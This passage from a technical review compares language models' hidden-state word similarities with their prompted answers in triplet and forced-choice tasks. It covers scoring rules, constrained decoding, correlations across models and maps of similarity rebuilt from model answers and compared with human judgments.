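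Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before trusting the score. If the total is below one half, the model is probably about to write something other than one of the options. They also began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". On all nine models they tested this way, the typical total rose from below one half to above it, and the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62.

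A low total probability for the answer words calls for caution, but the score may still be informative. In another of their tests, True and False typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ or less, yet comparing the two still separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.66. Similarly, in the Villuri logic test, the scores of a model that always wrote YES still contained useful information.

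Probabilities are also harder to compare in the triplet task, because the options are whole words. The probability of a word that spans several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, which puts a long, rare word such as *fingerlike* at a disadvantage whatever the anchor is. If two targets begin with the same token, their first-token probabilities can't distinguish them. Labelling the targets A and B would avoid both problems, but small models can have strong preferences for particular letters or positions. Ahnert and colleagues found that probability methods did poorly for small models in particular, so these methods may not help the models that most need them.

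### Reading replies more leniently

A researcher can also keep the written reply and relax the matching rule. The simplest relaxed rule accepts any reply that contains exactly one of the two targets. It would accept "Meow is closer", but it would reject "Meow is closer than rat" and count "Not meow" as a choice of "meow".

*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which a second language model reads the full reply and extracts the option the first model chose. The second model is told not to solve the question itself. It can also report that the reply contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones, and the share of usable replies is reported separately from accuracy. For reasoning models, *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) proposes adding a prompt that asks the model to restate its final answer, because these models' scores depend heavily on the rule used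 to extract it.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that extractors sometimes assign an option to a reply that doesn't contain a valid answer. On a two-option task, an option assigned this way would be right about half the time, so an extractor could raise a model's score from 0 to about 50% even if none of its replies contained a valid answer. They also found that different scoring rules give nearly the same results once the prompt fixes the format of the answer.

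On the triplet task, lenient reading should therefore change scores most with the minimal prompt, where it might turn many of the zeros into ordinary scores. It might do the same for OpenELM, depending on what those models wrote. With the full prompt, it can't raise Qwen-2.5-0.5B's score above 0.48, the best case.

### Forcing a valid answer

Constrained decoding prevents invalid answers by blocking, at every step, each token that could not lead to a permitted reply. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions this cannot lower expected accuracy. Let *Z*ₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens at step *t* of the correct answer. Blocking the others rescales the permitted ones to add up to 1, so:

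P(correct, constrained) = P(correct, free) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

Each *Z* is at most 1, so the probability of the correct answer rises or stays the same. This holds if the constraint permits the correct answer and the prompt and expected format don't change.

Suppose a model gives *meow* a probability of 0.3, *rat* 0.2 and "The" 0.5, and each target is a single token. Without the constraint, it writes the bare word *meow* 30% of the time. With the constraint, it does so 60% of the time (0.3/0.5). But the replies that began with "The" might have named *meow* 90% of the time, in which case a lenient reader would have counted 75% of the unconstrained replies as *meow* (0.3 + 0.45). So the guarantee holds against a strict matching rule, but forcing the answer can still lose choices that a human reader would have understood.

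Nguyen and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained output matched or beat free output when the prompt and format were the same, with gains of up to 17.4%. They attribute earlier reports that constraints hurt performance mostly to comparisons that also changed the prompt or format.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports such harm in very small models, including Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B from the triplet study. The tasks included short arithmetic and logic problems, and the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but cut the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, improved.

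Most of that loss depends on how generously the free replies are scored. Ray's 19.7% includes correct values inside malformed JSON. On a measure that penalises outputs software could not use, the free replies scored 12.0% and the constrained ones 11.0%, nearly a tie, as we would expect from the proof.

The result of Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. Qwen-2.5-1.5B had to turn requests into meeting entries, and its accuracy fell from 91.5% without the constraint to 48.0% with it, even though every output was valid in both cases. Nearly all the errors were wrong meeting lengths, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. If the unconstrained outputs already satisfied the same rules, blocking invalid tokens should have changed almost nothing, so some other difference between the two set-ups probably caused the drop.

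The triplet task is a mild case of constrained output because the reply only has to be one of two words, not JSON. If a model always writes its most probable token, the constraint changes only the invalid replies. Qwen-2.5-0.5B would then score between 0.44 and 0.48. The OpenELM models would get a score for the first time, but a forced choice between two words that the model was very unlikely to write is as suspect as any other low-probability score. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting an answer and found that restricting the output to valid options worked best on most of their surveys.

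### Asking again

Schiekiera and colleagues asked models to pick the two words most related to a cue from a list of 16. When a reply broke the rules, they used a repair prompt to tell the model its answer was invalid and restate the rules. If that failed, they asked up to five more times, with some randomness in the output so that the model wouldn't just repeat the same answer.

The share of usable replies rose from 85.3% to 96.2% overall. One model, rnj-1, went from 62.3% to 99.0%, while Mistral-7B improved only from 81.8% to 86.8%. Llama-3.1-8B broke the rules on 21% of its first attempts, although it gave almost no invalid answers in Linhardt and colleagues' study. How often a model gives invalid answers therefore depends a good deal on the task and the prompt.

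Schiekiera and colleagues dropped the replies that stayed invalid. That suits their purpose, but it would be riskier when measuring choice accuracy. A model that answered only the easiest 60% of triplets, and got 90% of those right, would score 90% if the researcher dropped the rest and 54% if the researcher counted them as wrong. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) counts unreadable answers as wrong because dropping them reduces the number of questions on which a model is judged.

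Counting invalid replies as wrong has the opposite fault, as the OpenELM zeros show. Linhardt and colleagues printed the share of invalid replies next to each score, so readers can work out the result under either rule.

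## Do the two scores move together across models?

Linhardt and colleagues measured both kinds of alignment in 15 instruction-tuned models. The table lists them from smallest to largest. The last column shows the representation–answer gap, the best-layer score minus the prompted score. It is blank for the four OpenELM models, which never gave a valid answer.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best-layer accuracy | Prompted accuracy | Invalid share | Gap |
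|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-270M | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 | |
| OpenELM-450M | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.00 | |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
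| OpenELM-3B | 3 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 1.00 | |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Minitron-4B | 4 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma2-9B | 9 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The best-layer scores lie between 0.77 and 0.82. Excluding OpenELM, the prompted scores run from 0.44 to 0.83, a range nearly eight times as wide. The three largest models answer as well as their hidden states would suggest. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that only the largest models do, but Phi-3.5-mini, about half the size of Qwen-2.5-7B, also does, though only with the full prompt. Minitron-4B, which is slightly larger than Phi-3.5-mini, falls 11 points short.

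### The two correlations

Linhardt and colleagues plot both scores against size but do not report how strongly the two scores correlate with each other. The rounded figures above give a correlation of 0.17 for the 11 models outside OpenELM. Prompted accuracy correlates with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.95, while best-layer accuracy correlates with it at only 0.24. (Taking the logarithm treats every doubling in size as an equal step.)

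On the best-fit line for the prompted scores, accuracy rises about 10 points with each doubling in model size. This trend can't continue for long, because one more doubling beyond 9 billion parameters would put the line at about 94%, far above the human reference level of 82%.

Correcting the scores for invalid answers barely changes the two main correlations, which become 0.12 and 0.95. Adding back the OpenELM models with their scores of zero gives 0.13 and 0.74. The second correlation drops because these models score zero at every size from 270 million to 3 billion parameters.

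So among these models, size predicts how well a model answers far better than its hidden-state score does, and adding the hidden-state score to size hardly improves the prediction. With size held constant, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

### Why 0.17 is hard to interpret

Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlation between the two scores precisely. The 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.48 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong positive relation, no relation, or a moderate negative one. A study of 11 models has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.75 or more. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with the same 80% chance would take about 85 models. The correlation with model size is clear even in this small set, with an interval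 of 0.83 to 0.99.

Removing a single model can change the first correlation considerably. It rises to 0.37 without Phi-3.5-mini and falls to −0.02 without Gemma2-9B. The positive sign depends on the two largest models, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which lead on both measures. Without them, the correlation is −0.41.

The intervals above also assume that the models are independent, but four of the 11 are Qwen models and three are Llama models. Models in a family tend to share training data and methods, so a quirk of one family can look like a general pattern. Studdiford and colleagues gave each family its own baseline in their regression, which is practical with 77 models, but 11 are too few for that to tell us much. Within the Llama family, the two scores rise together, from 0.80 to 0.82 for the hidden states and from 0.48 to 0.82 for the answers. But each step in the hidden-state score is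 only 0.01, about the size of its standard error.

The hidden-state scores also fall in a narrow range, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Of the 55 pairs of models, 24 have scores within one point of each other. The base models' hidden-state scores vary far more, but those models never received the written question.

Noise in the scores explains little of the weak correlation. The best-layer scores have a variance of 2.7 squared percentage points. A standard error of 0.8 points accounts for about 0.6 of that, and rounding for another 0.1. If these errors were independent, they would shrink a true correlation by about 14%, so removing them would raise the observed correlation from 0.17 to 0.20.

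Every model faced the same triplets, so their errors aren't fully independent, which makes differences between models easier to detect. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes between noise from a model's varying answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs, as Linhardt and colleagues did with their three seeds, reduces only the first kind. Comparing two models question by question reduces the second, because an unusually hard set of questions tends to lower both scores. For many tests, Wang finds that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. If that holds here, a gap of about 1.6 points between two models would be meaningful, whereas comparing only their overall scores would require a gap of about 2.2.

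The correlation depends heavily on which models are included. Linhardt and colleagues tested two reasoning models separately, both versions of DeepSeek-R1. The models' best-layer scores were only 0.64 and 0.71, but the larger one's answers matched people's on 80% of triplets, nine points more than its best layer. Adding this model alone to the 11 changes the correlation from 0.17 to −0.14. Its result also fits poorly with the idea that hidden states set an upper limit on answers. Linhardt and colleagues speculate that a model that writes out long chains of reasoning has less need for a human-like arrangement of isolated words, since it can work out the relation as it goes. They add that both models started from versions trained heavily on mathematics, which could also explain the low hidden-state scores.

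### The Qwen-2.5 series

The four Qwen-2.5 models belong to one family and differ mainly in size, so they allow a cleaner comparison than the full set. As size increases from 0.5 to 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, prompted accuracy rises from 0.44 to 0.57, 0.70 and 0.79, while best-layer accuracy barely changes (0.80, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.79). The smallest model has the highest best-layer accuracy of the four and the lowest prompted accuracy of all 11 models. The largest model's prompted answers match the human majority on about 890 more of the 2,539 triplets than the smallest model's do, but its best layer matches on about 25 fewer.

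One simple explanation for the middle of the series is that the hidden-state choice is available at every size, but smaller models more often name a word because of its position in the prompt. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose by position on 73% of triplets and otherwise gave the same word as its best layer, it would score 58%, which matches its accuracy on valid answers. For the 3-billion-parameter model, position would need to decide only about 13% of triplets. This explanation fits the large order effect in the smaller Qwen models, but random guessing on those triplets would produce the same scores.

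Neither choosing by position nor guessing explains the smallest model's score. Both would average 50%, but Qwen-2.5-0.5B gets only 46% of its valid answers right, and with this many triplets the difference is unlikely to be luck. The model seems to choose the word that people rejected slightly more often than the one they chose, and the study does not explore why.

The series is good evidence against one version of the claim that human-like representations predict human-like answers. Among these four models, prompted accuracy ranges from below 50% to nearly the human level at a hidden-state score of about 0.79.

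### Triplets on which models and people disagree

Linhardt and colleagues list some triplets on which people largely agreed but the models differed from them. In the oddest one, people chose *pier* as the match for *surfboard*, but the best layer of every model, base or instruction-tuned, placed *surfboard* closer to *toothbrush*.

The researchers suggest that people sometimes choose by association and models by type. This explanation fits *cat* and *dryer* better than *surfboard*, because a surfboard and a toothbrush are the same type of thing only in that both are manufactured objects. Someone who chose *pier* for *surfboard* may have picked it because it was the only word with any connection to surfing.

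Other research gives the idea some support. *Milk* and *jam* share few features but both belong to breakfast, and *The Emotional Facet of Subjective and Neural Indices of Similarity* reviews evidence that people judge things linked in this way as more similar. In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) adapted a classic psychological test of how strongly one word brings another to mind. Both people and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, showed stronger links for pairs like *lime* and *lemon* than for pairs like *sour* and *lemon*. But overlap in meaning predicted the strength of the link better in GPT-3 than in people, which is roughly the difference Linhardt and colleagues suspect.

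People do not always prefer association, though. *The role of action representations in thematic object relations* describes an experiment in which people also judged sets of three objects. They felt the strongest connection between objects that take part in a common action, followed by objects of the same type, and then objects that merely belong to the same scene. A surfboard and a pier belong to the same scene but don't take part in a common action, so by this ranking people should have chosen a good match in type over *pier*. A general rule that people choose by association would have to distinguish between kinds of association.

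The models do choose associated words when the alternative is unrelated. All the instruction-tuned models' best layers matched people on *pepperoni*, where the options were *pizza* and *scrubber*, and on *prism*, where they were *refraction* and *mentality*. Those triplets don't test the idea, because neither option was the same type of thing as the first word. Some of the disagreements suggest a third explanation, which is shared spelling. For *train*, the options were *training* and *railroad*, and every instruction-tuned model's best layer differed from the majority of people. Most people presumably chose *railroad*, in which case the models most likely chose *training* because it is spelled like *train*.

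Linhardt and colleagues also list ten triplets on which all but one of the instruction-tuned models gave written answers that opposed a strong human majority. A few again offer a choice between something of the same type and something associated, such as *kite* with *paraglider* and *string*, or *pigeon* with *kingfisher* and *courier*. Others fit neither description, such as *mixer* with *encoder* and *sealer*. None of the ten is among the ten disagreements listed for the same models' hidden states. This is only weak evidence that written answers and hidden states disagree with people on different triplets, because both lists are short selections of striking cases.

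A model whose best layer scores 80% disagrees with the human majority on about 500 triplets, so these ten examples cover only about 2% of its errors. The selection also favours errors the models share.

Some of the odder disagreements may come from the questions. Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues (2023) introduced the dataset in *The Three Terms Task*. They told raters to guess if necessary, then asked whether they knew each word. They dropped 98 triplets from their own analysis, 68 because more than eight raters did not know one of the words and 30 because more than eight found a word offensive. Linhardt and colleagues removed only the ties, so most of these triplets probably remain in their set. They make up under 4% of the total, so they can't shift the overall scores much, but they could easily account for a few items in a list chosen for strangeness.

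A proper test would compare how often people and models choose each target in every triplet where one target is the same type of thing as the anchor and the other is associated with it. Borghesani and colleagues did not label these relations, but they supplied entries from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that records, for example, that cats and rats are both mammals. A researcher could use these entries to find the matches in type automatically, but would still need human labels or a measure of how often the words appear together to find the associations.

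### The comparison nobody can make from the totals

These results don't show whether a model's hidden-state choice matches its written answer on individual triplets. Linhardt and colleagues report only total scores, but they needed both choices for every triplet to calculate them, so checking this would not require running any model again.

A suitable measure already exists in vision research. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared image-recognition networks with people by asking whether they made mistakes on the same pictures. Two accurate observers will often both be right by chance, so its measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. If the hidden-state choices are right on a share *p* of triplets and the answers on a share *q*, the expected agreement is:

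*c*ₑₓₚ = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Writing *c*ₒᵦₛ for the share of triplets on which both are right or both are wrong:

κ = (*c*ₒᵦₛ − *c*ₑₓₚ) / (1 − *c*ₑₓₚ)

Kappa is 1 if the two sets of errors always coincide. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which applies the measure to 45 vision models, notes that kappa is 0 exactly when the errors are independent, whatever the two accuracies are. A model can therefore become more accurate without its kappa changing.

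The published scores limit what the agreement could be in each Qwen model. These figures treat the few invalid answers as wrong choices.

| Model | Lowest possible agreement | Expected if errors are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24% | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 35% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 49% | 62% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58% | 67% | 100% |

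The smallest model's answers must differ from its hidden-state choices on at least 36% of triplets. For the largest model, whose two scores are equal, they could differ on anywhere from 0% to 42%. Expected agreement, in the middle column, rises from 46% to 67% purely because the answers become more accurate. Judged by raw agreement, larger models would therefore seem to follow their hidden states more closely even if there were no link between the two in any of the models.

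Kappa would avoid that problem, and 2,539 triplets are enough to estimate it for one model with a standard error of roughly 0.02. That is far more precise than any correlation across 11 models. As with choice accuracy, it would be best to choose the layer on separate triplets.

A positive kappa could arise just because some triplets are much easier than others. Hidden states and answers would both be right on *waterwheel* and both be more likely to fail on *cat*, even if the model never uses those hidden states to answer. A researcher could check for this by comparing a model's answers with the hidden states of *other* models. If the model's own hidden states match its answers no better than the other models' hidden states do, the agreement reflects the difficulty of the triplets and reveals little about that particular model. Schiekiera and colleagues use a similar control for whole tables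 of similarities, comparing each model's hidden states with a consensus computed from the other models.

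## Similarity structures rebuilt from a model's answers

Psychologists map how a person arranges word meanings by asking many similarity questions and looking for an arrangement of the words that would explain the answers. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), participants answered 3,600 triplet questions, 200 each, and an algorithm used 90% of the answers to place the words in a three-dimensional space. Distances in that space predicted 75% of the remaining answers, about the rate at which participants agreed with one another.

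The same approach works on language models. It gives researchers a similarity for every pair of words, whereas choice accuracy gives only one total score. Researchers can compare these similarities with those in the model's hidden states to test how closely its answers match its internal representations. They can also compare them with similarities rebuilt from people's answers, but that comparison doesn't involve hidden states.

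### From answers to a table of similarities

Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the forced-choice task, where a model picks two of 16 candidates, each of the 5,000 nouns served as a cue. For each cue, a program shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them into 313 lists, so each of them was a candidate exactly once per cue.

In the free-association task, the researchers gave the model only the cue and asked for five associated words. They repeated this 126 times per cue, with some randomness in the output. Both tasks yield about the same number of responses per cue (626 for forced choice and 630 for free association), but forced choice takes about 1.6 million prompts per model, compared with 630,000 for free association.

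The responses from each task go into a count matrix with a row for every cue and a column for every response word. Each cell counts how often the model gave that response to that cue. In forced choice, the count can only be 0 or 1 because each pairing comes up once.

Some words are popular answers to almost any cue, so two cues could look alike just because both attracted them. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore reweighted the counts with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). Write P(*i*, *j*) for the share of all responses that pair cue *i* with response *j*, and P(*i*) and P(*j*) for the overall shares of that cue and that response. Then:

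PPMI(*i*, *j*) = max(0, log [P(*i*, *j*) / (P(*i*) × P(*j*))])

The fraction compares how often a pairing occurs with how often it would occur if the model ignored the cue. In forced choice, if every cue has the same number of usable responses, the weight of a chosen word simplifies to log(5,000/*c*), where *c* is the number of cues for which the model chose it. A word chosen for 50 cues gets a weight of 4.6, and one chosen for 2,500 cues gets 0.7.

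The last step is to compute the cosine between two rows. *Cat* and *rat* are similar if the model tends to choose the same words for both, such as *tail* and *fur*. Choosing *rat* for the cue *cat* does not directly add to their similarity, because *rat* is never a candidate when it is the cue. A model could therefore prefer *meow* to *rat* in every triplet question about *cat* and still have *cat* closer to *rat* than to *meow* in its rebuilt table. So even if this table closely matched the hidden states, the hidden states might not predict individual answers.

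### Agreement with the same model's hidden states

Schiekiera and colleagues computed a second table from the centred hidden states at each layer and correlated it with the table from the answers, which is RSA applied within one model. For comparison, they also correlated the answer table with three tables built without the model's answers. One averaged the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models, which they call the cross-model consensus. The other two came from FastText, which assigns every word one fixed list of numbers, and BERT, an older and smaller language model.

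| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced-choice answers | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

These figures are averages over all the models, layers and ways of extracting the hidden states, so they don't have the upward bias of reporting only the best layer. Squaring the correlations shows that the two tables share about 18% of their variation for forced choice and about 3% for free association. Free association does no better than FastText, which has no connection to the model being tested.

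Schiekiera and colleagues point out that forced choice, using only text, reaches a correlation of 0.43, roughly 58% of the consensus's 0.74. It accounts for about a third as much variation as the consensus does.

The researchers also compared each noun's nearest neighbours in the two tables. On average, one of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the hidden states (20%) is also among the five closest in the forced-choice table. That is far above the chance rate of about one in a thousand, but the other models' hidden states share between two and three of the five. Among the 200 nearest neighbours, the forced-choice overlap rises to 29%. Answers and hidden states match least on the closest words, and triplets like the one with *cat*, *rat* and *meow* depend on distinctions between such words, since *rat* and *meow* are both close to *cat*.

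Free association does almost as well as forced choice on the five nearest neighbours, with an overlap of 18%. It does worse on the wider similarity structure, which includes many weakly related words.

### Which hidden states match the answers

The correlation also depends on the text around the word when the researcher reads its hidden states. For forced choice, the mean correlation was 0.35 with an average over 50 ordinary sentences, 0.43 when the word appeared in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and 0.46 when it appeared in the forced-choice instructions without the candidates.

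Hidden states may match answers better with short prompts because these keep the focus on the word, while averaging over sentences mixes in their topics and the word's different senses. This is more likely than an effect of taking hidden states and answers from the same task, since the free-association instructions also gave 0.46 for forced choice, and the similarities from FastText, BERT and the other models rose in much the same way. The match with forced choice also peaked earlier with the three short prompts, about 30% of the way through the network, compared with 72% for the sentence average.

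Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the 50-sentence average was the *best* source for predicting human ratings of words. They used trained probes instead of cosines, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, the hidden states that best predict human judgments may not be the ones that best match the model's own answers, which would make it harder to predict those answers from a human-like layer.

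The average correlation for individual models ranged from 0.08, for Qwen-2.5-7B with the sentence average, to 0.55, for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions. In the triplet study, Qwen-2.5-7B's best layer and its answers had agreed equally well with people, so its low correlation here may be due more to the sentence average than to the model.

All eight models have at least 7 billion parameters. In the triplet study, the gap between hidden states and answers had nearly closed by that size, so these correlations provide little evidence about the small models, whose poor answers need explaining.

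### Why constrained questions recover more

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to its fuller count matrix. In free association, a model gave about 623 usable responses per cue, but these contained only about 22 different words, so most of the 126 runs repeated earlier answers. An average model used about 18,600 different words across all cues. Each cue's row in the matrix was therefore nearly empty, and two rows often had few or no words in common. If *cat* shares no words with either *truck* or *democracy*, both cosines are 0 and don't show which pair is more similar.

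In forced choice, each row contains about 610 different words out of a fixed set of 5,000. Even if a model chose at random, two rows would share about 74 words (610 × 610/5,000), so there is nearly always some overlap to compare. The model must also pick two candidates when none of the 16 is closely related to the cue, and these picks carry information about weak relations that would never come up in free association.

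Other results fit this explanation. Compressing the free-association table to a few hundred dimensions, which merges words that occur in similar patterns, improved its match with the hidden states. The same compression barely changed the match for the forced-choice table, which had less room for improvement. Forced choice also had its largest advantage on abstract nouns. Its correlation was 0.32 higher than free association's for nouns about thinking, but only 0.10 higher for foods.

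Forced choice also used about two and a half times as many prompts as free association. On the first attempt in forced choice, the researchers took the model's most probable reply, while free association always involved random sampling. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of how full the table is. In their summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that constraining a model's choices gives "a clearer readout" than letting it respond freely.

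Their forced-choice data could also support a more direct test. Each trial records which two of 16 words a model chose for a cue, and both the trials and the models are public. A researcher could check how often those two words were also the closest to the cue in the model's hidden states. This would show whether hidden states predict single answers, without comparing whole tables. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest triplet questions as a task for future work.

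### What a model's answers add to other models' hidden states

*Cat* is closer to *rat* than to *truck* in almost any language model, so one model's answers will partly match another's hidden states. A correlation of 0.43 is therefore not enough to show that the answers reveal much about one model in particular.

To measure what was specific to each model, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted its hidden-state similarities with a regression. They fitted the regression on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining nouns. A baseline using FastText, BERT and the consensus of the other models explained an average of 56.9% of the variance in the test pairs. Adding the model's own forced-choice similarities raised this by 2.2 percentage points, while adding its free-association similarities instead raised it by 0.2 points.

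The gain from forced choice averaged 2.2 points but varied, reaching 15.9 points for Gemma-2-9B with the sentence average. Without centring the hidden states, the average gain fell to 0.4 points.

Another of their tests seems to suggest that the similarities contain much more model-specific information. They trained a classifier to recognise which of the eight models a word's similarities came from. On words it had not seen in training, it was right 99.96% of the time with forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words, compared with 58.7% for free association. Chance was 12.5%.

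The two results are compatible because a classifier can identify a model from small but consistent differences. Those differences need not come from how the model arranges meanings. For example, a model that often picked candidates by their position in the list would choose more or less random words for each cue. This would lower all of its similarities, and a classifier could recognise the model from that alone.

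The size of the consensus matters for anyone testing a closed model. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that forced choice could be used to measure such a model's hidden similarities. But on their figures, averaging the hidden states of seven open models would do better, at 0.74 against 0.43, without asking the closed model any questions. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones as closely as they resemble each other, which outsiders can't verify.

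The 0.74 may also make the consensus look like a better predictor than it is. Its hidden states come from the same prompts and spellings as those of the model it predicts, so some of the agreement may have little to do with meaning. With the sentence average, the consensus correlation fell to 0.57, compared with about 0.80 for the short prompts.

### Comparing rebuilt maps with people

Studdiford and colleagues used the method for its other purpose, comparing 77 models with people. Their 128 objects come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs, and vary in size, familiarity and whether they are living or man-made. The questions took the form "Which item is most similar to lion: banjo or car?", with an instruction to reply only with the item's name. For base models, the prompt also ended with "Answer:" so that they would continue with an answer.

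There are just over a million possible questions about 128 objects, so each model's 35,000 answers cover about 3.4% of them. An algorithm called ordinal embedding fills in the rest. It gives each object a position in a 30-dimensional space and adjusts the positions until the distances fit the answers as well as possible. If *D* is the squared distance between two objects, the probability that a model judges *i* closer to *j* than to *k* is:

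P(*j* over *k*) = *f*(*D*ᵢₖ − *D*ᵢⱼ)

The function *f* rises with the difference between the distances and equals one half when they are equal. An answer that contradicts many others therefore has a limited effect on the map, because the algorithm can treat it as a chance error, whereas choice accuracy counts every wrong answer in full. The researchers estimated that they needed about 26,900 answers for a reliable map (128 objects × 30 dimensions × 7, the base-2 logarithm of 128) and collected more to be safe.

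The human map came from an earlier project in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgments. To compare a model's map with it, Studdiford and colleagues used a Procrustes fit, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map until its points lie as near as possible to the matching points in the other. The score is:

*R*² = 1 − (remaining squared distance between the maps) / (total squared spread of the human map)

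A perfect match scores 1. Even a map built from meaningless answers will usually score a little above 0, because the fit uses the most favourable rotation. The models' scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J-6B to 0.492 for the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B. Two other ways of comparing the maps, RSA and CKA, ranked the models almost identically.

The people judged photographs, while the models judged words. Photographs of a grapefruit and a tennis ball make their shape and colour more obvious than their names do. The tasks also differed, since the people picked the odd one out of three objects and the models compared two objects with a third. The researchers showed that the two mapping algorithms give nearly identical results on the same human answers (*R*² = 0.99). This rules out the algorithm as a source of error, but the use of photographs could still be one.

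### Instruction tuning and model size

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how well a model's map matched the human one. For several models, the published ranking includes both the base version and the tuned version:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
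| Gemma-2-9B | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |

The base models' scores are erratic. Gemma-3-27B scores less than half as high as Gemma-2-27B before tuning but slightly higher after it. The gap before tuning may come from a difference in how the two base models continue a question. That is at least as plausible as the newer model having learned much less about concepts such as lions and banjos, which seems unlikely.

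A few model families have public versions from different stages of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Instella-3B, training on example responses raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17. Training on pairs of better and worse responses then added 0.01 to 0.08. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised OLMo-2-13B's score by 0.008 but lowered OLMo-2-7B's by 0.116.

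The study also includes Llama-3.1-8B in this comparison, but its stages look mislabelled. The score for the "base" model, 0.358, is the same as Tulu-3-8B's score in the full ranking, and Tulu-3-8B has been post-trained. The apparent fall to 0.301 after training on examples is therefore probably not real.

Larger models tended to match people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and *R*². Studdiford and colleagues fitted a regression with all the model properties at once to separate their influences. Instruction-tuned models scored about 0.13 higher than otherwise similar base models. Models also did better if they had longer hidden states, wider MLP sub-blocks or a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Parameter count no longer made a significant difference.

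Size may still matter. A transformer's parameter count depends mostly on how many layers it has and how wide they are, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the count. Once the regression includes the widths, the coefficient for parameter count measures only whether, of two models with equally wide layers, the one with more parameters matches people better. The researchers found only low to moderate overlap among their predictors, so the regression is usable, but this coefficient leaves out the effect of widening the layers, which is one of the main ways to make a model larger.

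The effect of context length is odd, since a question about three objects fills very little of the context window. Context length is probably a proxy for something else, such as newer and more thorough post-training, and the researchers interpret it this way too.

The scores also level off as models grow, which a single straight-line correlation doesn't show. Among the tuned Gemma-3 models, *R*² rises from 0.085 at 270 million parameters to 0.438 at 4 billion, but is only 0.460 at 27 billion. Among the tuned Gemma-2 models, it rises from 0.321 at 2 billion to 0.440 at 9 billion, then falls slightly to 0.433 at 27 billion. Linhardt and colleagues' prompted scores rose steeply over much the same range, up to 9 billion parameters. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions on size suggest. Both found that answers improve quickly with size among small models, and Studdiford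 and colleagues found that the improvement slows among larger ones.

The main findings also held for 213 emotion words, such as *dread* and *love*, where the advantage of instruction tuning was even larger, at 0.235. The researchers also collected 1.2 million answers about all 1,854 objects from one of the best models and one of the worst, and the scores were much the same as those from the sample of 128 objects.

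### Knowledge and compliance in one score

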